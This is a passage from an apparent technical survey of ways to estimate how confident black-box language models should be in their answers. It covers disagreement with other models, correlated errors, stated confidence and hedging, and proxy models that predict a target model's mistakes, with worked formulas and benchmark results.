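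They draw ten replies from the target and compute the average disagreement among them. If this is below a lower threshold, they accept the answer, and if it is above an upper one, they flag it as an error. Only for scores in between do they draw ten replies from the verifier and compute

D = 1 − average entailment between target replies and verifier replies,

flagging the answer if D is too high. With a verifier that always told the truth, and an accurate entailment model, the average entailment would be the chance that the target is right.

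Xue and colleagues tested 20 target-verifier pairs on three question sets. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC over self-agreement was 0.10 on two of the sets and 0.07 on the third. Consulting the verifier on 72% to 87% of the questions achieved 95% of that gain. Even a verifier weaker than the target helped, provided it didn't get too much weight.

Hamidieh and colleagues use a panel of models instead of one verifier. Their U_within is the degree score of the target's replies. With n replies from each model and a similarity s between texts, they also define

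U_total = 1 − average over the panel of (1/n²) ΣΣ s(rₖ, qⱼ)

U_between = U_total − U_within

where the r's are the target's replies and the q's are those of a panel model. They treat U_within as aleatoric uncertainty and U_between as epistemic. When the two are added, U_within cancels out, so the total is just the average disagreement between the target and the panel.

Suppose the panel has four models, three of which always say Canberra and one of which always says Sydney:

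| Target's ten replies | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.54 | −0.065 | 0.475 |
| Sydney every time | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The total ranks the three cases correctly, including the two that resampling can't distinguish. In the middle row, the "between" score is negative because the target's replies agree with the panel's more than they agree with one another, so this score doesn't purely measure missing knowledge.

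The main experiment tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Both methods used ten replies per question, either all from the target or two from each model. The total score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The gains were 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. They were smaller where right answers can take many forms, since the panel's replies may then differ from a good answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

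Hamidieh and colleagues disagree with Xue and colleagues about when to consult other models. Hamidieh's group found that disagreement with the panel best separated right answers from wrong ones when the target's own replies agreed with each other, and it still did so among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement. Xue and colleagues' rule accepts those answers unchecked. This saves money and does well on average, but it lets through a wrong answer that the target repeats every time. A user worried about stable errors would do better to spend the verifier's budget on answers with high self-agreement.

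*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to combine models, called MUSE. It asks each model a yes-or-no question ten times and records the fraction of "yes" replies. One version starts with the model whose fraction is furthest from 0.5, then adds the others in order of confidence until disagreement in the group jumps by more than a set amount. Disagreement is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's fractions and the group's mean. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical. The group's mean becomes the final probability.

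The results on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, are mixed. The best-calibrated version had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.38. The strongest single model, sampled on its own, had a worse AUROC (0.63) but a much better ECE (0.19). Kruse and colleagues stress the comparison with that model's token probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.57. Starting from the most confident model is also risky when the aim is to catch confident errors, because the procedure may leave out models that would have answered differently.

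### When models share their mistakes

Other models can reveal an error only if they don't make it too, but models learn from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared origins.

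More recent measurements also show that different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 GPQA questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. About 5 matches would be expected from how often each model picked each option.

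Tan and colleagues' results look much more encouraging. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Much of the difference arises because this figure includes questions that the second model got right, while the others cover only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' questions also called for free text, which allows far more wrong answers than the three in a multiple-choice question, and none of those answers had been written to be tempting. The low figure is closer to what a user needs, which is the chance that a second model will repeat the target's error. But it comes from one pair of models, and the larger one was probably more accurate.

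Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each model misjudges 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 10% of the claims each model accepts are false. If the errors were independent, only 1.2% of the claims that both accept would be false. With a correlation of 0.25 for both kinds of error, 3.8% would be false, so agreement still helps, but the remaining risk is about three times as high as with independent errors.

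Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their text answers on false claims. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. In tests that read the models' internal states, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading those states the rate rose slightly. Since the formula depends heavily on the error rates, a more accurate second model usually helps more than one that is less similar to the first. Adding many models also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

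They also describe a check that needs no marked answers. The user asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Once corrected for the models' general tendency to say "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the data.

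Agreement between models is the weakest evidence that an answer is right when the question has a popular wrong answer, when there are few options, or when one model is derived from the other. If a question has only one right answer, disagreement is more informative, because at least one model must be wrong.

### The target model or the question?

Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 70%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They disagree on about a third of questions, and on those questions the stronger model is wrong about 15% of the time and the weaker one about 90%. To estimate the probability that the target model is wrong when another model disagrees with it, a user therefore needs some record of the target's accuracy.

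The scores also differ in how much they depend on the target. Hamidieh and colleagues' total compares the target's replies with the panel's, so a target that says Sydney gets a different score from one that says Canberra. Two targets that always give the same answer get the same score, even if they arrive at it differently, which is acceptable for judging the answer itself. MUSE produces a single score for a pool of models, which stays the same whichever model the user relies on. *CoE*, which adds the models' average semantic entropy to their divergence from the group's mean, is explicitly described as "a system-level uncertainty measure". Scores like these are closer to measuring the difficulty of the question than the uncertainty of a particular model.

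Even a score that compares the target with a panel assumes that the panel is, on average, close to the truth. Hamidieh and colleagues make this assumption explicit by defining epistemic uncertainty as distance from an ideal model, then using the panel in place of that model. A target that is more accurate than the panel will look uncertain when it is right and the panel is wrong. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On the 14% of questions where at least one model was right but the majority was not, comparison with the other models would have counted against a correct answer.

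## Can the model simply be asked how sure it is?

Asking a model how confident it is takes only a few extra words in the prompt and one reply. Researchers call the answer verbalised confidence, whether it is a number or a phrase. In principle, it can also catch errors that resampling misses, because it doesn't depend on how well several replies agree. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten could still put its confidence at 30%. In practice, the number can be badly wrong, as with the model that was "100% confident" of a false Antarctic temperature.

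### Four ways to ask

| Method | Sample instruction | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| One number | "Think step by step, then give your answer and your confidence in it from 0 to 100." | The number |
| TopK | "Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is right." | The highest number |
| Verbalised probability distribution (VPD) | "List every possible answer with its probability. Include 'none of the above' and make the total 1." | The highest number given to a listed answer |
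| Hedging words | "Give your answer and say whether it is almost certain, likely, unlikely or has almost no chance of being right." | A number that the user has assigned to the phrase |

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, trace much of this research back to Lin, Hilton and Evans, who in 2022 asked a language model for percentages and then trained it further to make them better calibrated. Someone who can only send prompts can't do that training. But Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the chat models of the time often gave usable numbers without it. They compared stated confidence with the majority share of ten sampled replies. For ChatGPT on science exam questions, the calibration error was 0.256 for the majority share, 0.234 for one stated number, 0.132 with two guesses and 0.065 with four. (Their description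 suggests that they squared the gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with other ECEs.)

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before answering. The extra guesses improved ranking much less. On the paper's ranking measure, which is not AUROC, ChatGPT scored 0.744 with one number and 0.763 with four guesses. On questions about common misconceptions, the calibration error was still 0.203 with four guesses.

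Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of prompts, combined them with repeated sampling, and found that models tended to overstate their confidence. In an extreme case from *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence for its answers to object-counting problems, but only about half of those answers were right.

The probabilities in a TopK reply can be inconsistent. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) give an example in which the probabilities of two competing answers add up to 110%. Their method, VPD, prevents this by requiring a total of 1, with the probability of any unlisted answers assigned to "none of the above". They tested it on multiple-choice and open questions, many of them medical. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, asking for one number gave an ECE of 0.263 and an AUROC of 0.648, asking for two guesses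 gave 0.178 and 0.734, and asking for a full distribution gave 0.136 and 0.760. The accuracy of the answers barely changed.

Wang, Ma and Liu also tested the prompt with parts removed. Without the rule about the total, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When software then divided the numbers by their total, ECE fell to 0.109, so simple arithmetic was enough for calibration. On open questions, though, this division gave a lower AUROC (0.674) than having the model make the numbers add up itself (0.718). Removing the "none of the above" option had the largest effect on a small model, Qwen3 4B, whose ECE on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

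VPD works less well when the possible answers are hard to list. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Qwen3 4B had a worse ECE and Brier score on OlympiadBench, a set of mathematical reasoning problems, when it gave a distribution than when it gave a single number.

Wang and Zhang compared all four ways of asking on three sets of open questions, using four models. They also tried a version with five replies, which groups the replies by meaning, averages the stated confidence for each group and takes the answer with the highest average. These are averages over all models and questions:

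| Method | AUROC, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, one reply | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| TopK | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| VPD | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Hedging words | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the same benchmark, methods that only compared sampled replies had average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78. A single VPD reply therefore ranked answers about as well as agreement among five replies, with a fraction of the computation. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Extra replies didn't always improve calibration, though. On questions within a conversation, which the stronger models answered correctly about nine times in ten, a few stray replies could pull the average confidence too low.

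*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for asking. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further replies. But the first model made only nine errors and the second eight, so a few different answers could have changed these figures a lot, and three replies give a very coarse measure of agreement. The paper's test of wording is more useful. Asking again about the same answers with equivalent prompts changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which would have changed 4% to 9% of decisions under a rule that accepts answers above 0.8.

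### Combining the number with other evidence

Stated confidence and agreement among replies can fail on different questions, so several methods combine them. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced one called BSDetector. The user samples several replies, then shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain. In Wang and Zhang's version, the score is

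C = 0.7a + 0.3r

where a is the agreement between the answer and the sampled replies, and r is 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect".

These weights limit how much the self-check can lower the score of an error the model repeats. If a model answers "Sydney" every time, a is 1, and the score is 0.7 even if the model then calls the answer incorrect. A "Canberra" answer with an agreement of 0.6 scores only slightly higher, at 0.72, if the model calls it correct.

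Instructions can raise or lower the confidence a model states, and SteerConf, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses this. The method poses each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious instruction is to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". On the object-counting problems, this instruction alone had a large effect, and the answers to which GPT-3.5 still gave 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

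The full method multiplies the mean of the five stated confidences, μ, by two terms that measure stability:

C = μ × κ_ans × κ_conf, where κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here κ_ans is the share of the most common answer and σ is the standard deviation of the five numbers. Suppose the numbers, from the most cautious instruction to the boldest, are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers are Canberra. The mean is 0.78, κ_ans is 0.8 and κ_conf is 0.82, so the score is 0.51.

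Neither stability term can exceed 1, so the score is never higher than the mean. This suits overconfident models but would make a well-calibrated one look too unsure. The method also gives a lower score to a model that follows the instructions closely, because doing so spreads out its stated numbers. The rule for choosing the final answer is also odd, because it picks one of the five replies according to where the score falls between the lowest and highest stated numbers. In the example, this selects the reply to the plain instruction. If that reply named Sydney, the user would receive "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.51, even though agreement on Canberra helped raise that figure.

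Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from a different weakness. A model that knows little about a subject may accept whatever claim the prompt contains. For instance, it might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method, DiNCo, asks about the answer and several rivals one at a time, then divides the confidence in the answer by the total:

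β = max(1, C(y) + Σ C(y′) u(y′) k(y′))

C_DiNCo = ½a + ½ C(y)/β

Here y is the answer, the sum runs over its rivals y′, and a is again the agreement among sampled replies. An entailment model supplies the two weights. The weight u is lower for a rival that repeats another, and k is lower for one that doesn't contradict the answer. If the two birth years were the only candidates, β would be 1.2, and the confidence in 1980 would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 before being averaged with a.

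Unlike the consistency measures, DiNCo can give different scores to two answers that a model repeats every time:

| Repeated answer | Stated confidence in it | Confidence in the rivals | β | DiNCo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | Sydney 0.1, Melbourne 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Sydney, from a model that accepts most claims | 0.9 | Canberra 0.9, Melbourne 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| Sydney, from a model that rejects the rivals | 0.9 | Canberra 0, Melbourne 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

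The last row shows a settled misconception, which the method can't detect. To see how often the more detectable kind of error occurs, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3 8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The model's total confidence across the ten answers tended to be higher on questions it had got wrong. On average, DiNCo's ECE was lower than the best alternative's by 0.077 on trivia and 0.092 on SimpleQA, and DiNCo with ten calls to the model gave better results than measuring agreement among 100 replies.

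However, their analysis of Qwen3 8B took the model's confidence from the probability of the token "Yes", which a black-box user can't see. Wang and Zhang tested a text-only version and found that DiNCo and SteerConf stood out among the more complex methods. But to get several different candidates more directly, they had the model list five in one reply, with a confidence for each. The model then no longer judges each claim alone, so this is closer to taking TopK confidences and dividing them by their total.

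### Numbers or hedging words?

Models rarely hedge unless the prompt asks them to. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They asked each model for a short explanation, with hedges if it was uncertain, followed by its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read each reply with the number removed and rated how certain it sounded. On average, these ratings were about 10% better than the stated numbers on both AUROC and ECE. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, by contrast, hedging words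 did worst of the four ways of asking.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies scored hedges. Wang and Zhang used a fixed table that gives each phrase the same number for every model. No such table can be right for everyone. According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and they take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is more serious.

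Tian and colleagues measured how much the table matters by scoring GPT-4's phrases with two sets of values. Its calibration error on science questions was 0.148 with values from a survey of 123 people and 0.028 with values fitted to GPT-4's accuracy on marked questions. The measure of ranking barely differed, at 0.835 and 0.828. A poor table can therefore explain much of the hedging method's bad calibration but little of its weak ranking. A short list of phrases also causes many ties, which a better table can't break.

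The ratings in the 80-model study, meanwhile, reflect more than hedging. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions, that the judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain, and that many of them were wrong. The ratings therefore ranked these models' answers well even if the models hadn't expressed any doubt. Results for individual models fit this explanation:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, rated hedges |
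|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.18 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.85 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

The ratings look far better than the stated number for the weakest models, whose numbers are close to guesses, but the number does as well or better for the strongest models. Wang and Zhang's results follow the same pattern, since most of the hedging method's shortfall against a single number came from their two stronger models. The studies therefore disagree less than their averages suggest, and neither supports preferring hedges to numbers when using a strong model. But they used different kinds of questions, and neither scored the same replies both ways, so it isn't clear exactly how much of the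 gap comes from scoring.

For both kinds of self-report, the larger of the 80 models usually gave better-calibrated confidence than the smaller ones, though the gains levelled off. Both kinds also ranked answers better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, with a difference in AUROC of more than 10%. Calibration was a poor predictor of ranking, and for hedges the two were almost uncorrelated across models. In a smaller test on the Qwen3 family, an answer's agreement with ten further replies was usually a better measure than either self-report. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.689 for the stated number and 0.705 for the hedges.

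### What does a stated number measure?

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it reflects whether the answer is true, but the model could also base it on habits of speech or on how strongly it favours one answer. To investigate this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. Before answering each question, the model had to predict how much probability it would give to the right option.

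Before training, a model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the researchers had held out. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers read the trained prediction from the model's internal states, not its text.

On questions unlike those in training, however, the prediction mostly followed output consistency, which is how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. One of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, was trained on some medical topics and tested on others. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On many questions it chose the same wrong option nearly every time, yet it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation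 was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

When the researchers gave questions on science or medicine to models trained on arithmetic, the models' stated confidence again followed how consistent their answers were. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two separate things. They had learned to estimate how settled their answers were in general, an ability that appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. They had also learned which kinds of question they tended to get right, which an outside observer could learn from the same examples.

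If ordinary stated confidence works in the same way, then on unfamiliar questions it is mainly a substitute for resampling that takes less computation, and it will miss the same consistently repeated errors. Wang and Zhang's results seem to count against this, because confidence numbers stated in five replies ranked answers better than agreement among five replies did. But the numbers could have helped only by measuring consistency more finely, since five replies can show only a few levels of agreement. A better test would be whether stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones when the model always repeats its answer. Yax and colleagues tested only small models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Larger models that reason through a problem may detect mistakes that these could not.

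### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, look better calibrated in the 80-model study. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B's ECE for stated numbers fell from 0.320 to 0.073, but its accuracy also rose from 59% to 84%. If a model gave 90% confidence for every answer, that rise in accuracy alone would reduce its ECE from 0.31 to 0.06. AUROC, which doesn't automatically improve with accuracy, rose only from 0.712 to 0.764.

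In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that large reasoning models tend to state the same few high confidence numbers. They sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the numbers were mostly high even when the answers were wrong.

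Developers can try to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. One common reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.2 earns −0.04. A model therefore gains by lowering its confidence in answers that are likely to be wrong.

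When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with this reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. They explain this with a proof that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model produces that value. If a model almost never outputs 0.2, it gets almost no training on when 0.2 would be right. It can still lower its average error by moving from one high value to another, such as from 0.95 to 0.9. After training, the model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

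To fix this, they train the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 replies to each question and replace the stated confidence in each reply with the average of z (1 if the reply is right, 0 if it is wrong) and the model's success rate on that question. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right replies get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. These targets separate right answers from wrong ones but still average 0.6 over all the replies, which matches the success rate. The training uses equal numbers of replies for each confidence value and leaves out the reasoning in wrong replies so that the model doesn't learn to copy mistakes. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

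Only someone who can train the model can apply this remedy, but a black-box user can check for the problem by looking at the confidence numbers in past replies. If nearly all of them are 90 or 95, they do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration won't change that.

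## Can a second model predict when the first is right?

A user who can't see inside the target model can still run a small open model on their own computer, read its token probabilities and train it further. Several methods use such a proxy model to estimate the target's uncertainty. The cross-model methods described earlier compare the answers of several models. The methods below instead take the confidence score from the proxy itself, and they make very different assumptions about how alike the two models are:

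| Use of the proxy | Confidence score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lending its confidence | The proxy's confidence in its own answer | Both models find the same questions hard |
| Imitating the target | How readily the proxy, trained on the target's replies, would have written the target's answer | Copying the target's wording also copies the gaps in its knowledge |
| Judging | The proxy's verdict on the target's answer | The proxy can spot errors that the target makes, so too much likeness is a drawback |
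| Learning from marked answers | The prediction of a proxy trained on answers marked right or wrong | New errors resemble the marked ones, but the two models needn't be alike |

### Borrowing another model's confidence

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) took answers from commercial models and confidence scores from Llama 2 70B, an open model. Llama and the commercial models answered the same multiple-choice questions, and the score was the probability Llama gave its own choice. Llama never saw the commercial model's answer, so if GPT-4 chose Sydney and Llama chose Canberra with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer would still get a confidence of 0.9.

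These are the average AUROCs on 12 sets of questions, with the last column showing a weighted average of the two scores:

| Target | Target's stated confidence | Llama's confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama's confidence helped a lot with GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was close to random, but hardly at all with GPT-4. Combining Llama's confidence with GPT-4's own worked better, mainly because Llama's scores broke ties. GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions, and adding Llama's probability with a weight of just 0.1% raised the AUROC to 0.692.

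The method depends on the two models being right on the same questions. GPT-4's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with that of Llama 2 70B and 0.19 with that of the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also worse at predicting when GPT-4 was right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama's confidence predicted GPT-4's correctness with an AUROC below 0.55, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's own stated confidence.

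Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, used a proxy model's samples, rather than its probabilities, to predict the errors of larger models, including GPT-5.2. They drew five replies per question from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and measured the replies' semantic entropy. The AUROC was 0.467, slightly below chance. One likely reason is that the questions were hard. If a small model can answer very few of them, the spread of its replies won't show which ones a stronger model can answer.

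### Training a proxy to imitate the target

In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) first try to make the proxy more like the target. They take about 100 prompts, half from real conversations and half from the question set used in the test. For each prompt, they draw one reply from the target at a temperature near 0 and 14 at a higher temperature. They discard replies that are very short or repetitive, then keep the low-temperature reply and the nine most similar to it. A user whose provider fixes the temperature would have to adapt this step.

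They then train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these replies, which number about 1,000, by minimising

L = L_task + λ L_reg

L_task is low when the proxy gives high probability to the target's tokens. L_reg comes from a discriminator, another small model trained to distinguish the proxy's replies from the target's. It is low when the discriminator classifies the proxy's replies as the target's. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training alternates between the discriminator and the proxy, so that each adapts as the other improves.

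To score a new answer, Cui and colleagues run the target's text through the proxy and read its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 12 and 11. To keep the lost information, the method turns the K highest logits at each position into weights αₖ, setting any negative ones to 0, and computes

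EU = K / Σ(αₖ + 1)

With K = 2, this is 0.4 for the low pair and 0.08 for the high pair. Cui and colleagues interpret a high value as missing knowledge. A second quantity, AU, measures how evenly the weights are spread. An even spread may just mean that several words would fit. Cui and colleagues multiply AU by EU at each token and average the result over the most uncertain fifth of the tokens.

For GPT-4's answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on trivia. The best sampling method in each case scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58. But the Llama model achieved most of this performance without imitation. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.778 for GPT-4 before training on the target's replies and 0.808 after. When the target was Llama 2 70B, the scores were 0.780 and 0.802, and for Qwen3 32B, 0.723 and 0.748.

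Even those gains of 0.02 to 0.03 may not show that the proxy learned anything specific to the target model. Half of the training prompts came from the test's own question set, so the proxy may just have adapted to that kind of question. A better check would be to train it on one model's replies and use it to score another's answers.

Imitation also has a built-in limit, because a perfect copy of a model that always answers "Sydney" would give "Sydney" a high probability too. The method therefore needs a proxy that is unsure where the target is wrongly confident, which may be why a larger proxy did worse. With Llama 2 70B as the target, an 8-billion-parameter proxy scored 0.780, while a 3-billion-parameter one scored 0.802. Cui and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more overconfident.

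### Asking another model to judge

A judge reads the question and the target's answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has an advantage in judging its own answers. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which answers were right on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen's predictions were better for both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%.

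They then hid the answers, so that knowing the right one would not help. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama was right 78.3% of the time, so always predicting "right" would have done at least as well, and the comparison shows very little. Research on models' internals gives their conclusion some support. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a wrong fact as when it recalls a right one.

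A judge can also use the target's record without being trained on it. Xiao and colleagues added the five most similar cases from a set of marked answers to the judge's prompt. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 for answers by Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.725 to 0.796 for answers by Gemma 3 27B. With a smaller judge, the examples made the scores slightly worse.

Untrained judges did much worse on the harder questions that Hayes and colleagues used. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.532, although some of the answers were its own. Jev, a commercial model built for decisions of this kind, reached 0.666 on the questions without images, and it gave different scores when asked the same thing twice. Both models saw at most 800 characters (about 130 words) of each answer, so they often judged a solution without seeing all of it.

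### Learning from marked answers

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, trained a small language model to predict the target's accuracy from its questions and answers. Their method, called APRICOT, groups similar questions and computes how often the target was right in each group. The proxy then learns to minimise

(p̂ᵢ − accuracy in the group of question i)²

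where p̂ᵢ is its predicted confidence in answer i. One group contains three questions about how many fluid ounces there are in an imperial pint, or in a fraction of one. If the target gets two of them right, the proxy learns a confidence of 0.67 for all three answers, including the wrong one. The training therefore mostly teaches the proxy how well the target does on each topic, although in a group of three, each answer still determines a third of its own training value.

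Ulmer and colleagues used about 12,000 marked answers from GPT-3.5 for each of two question sets, and also tested a version that saw only the questions:

| Score | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, questions within a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| APRICOT, question only | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| APRICOT, question and answer | 0.72 | 0.82 |

On trivia, showing the proxy GPT-3.5's answer barely improved its predictions. The proxy relied almost entirely on what it had learned about which kinds of question GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. The answer helped much more in the conversations.

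*Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) later tested APRICOT on other data and found lower AUROCs, about 0.60 to 0.69. In one comparison, the target's stated confidence ranked answers better than APRICOT did (0.685 compared with 0.607) but had a much higher calibration error (0.512 compared with 0.111).

APRICOT needs a new proxy for each target model. Xiao and colleagues instead trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on marked answers from eight models and named the answering model in each prompt. This shared proxy had an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers, compared with 0.857 for a proxy trained only on that model's answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the two figures were 0.865 and 0.811. The shared proxy had far more training examples, but most came from other models. Much of what predicts one model's errors must therefore also predict other models' errors.

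### Pinocchio

Hayes and colleagues used the same approach on recent commercial models. Their proxy, Pinocchio, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 32,419 marked responses from four strong models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three weaker ones (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. The researchers mostly chose benchmarks on which strong models are right 20% to 80% of the time, because a proxy can't learn what errors look like if there are hardly any.

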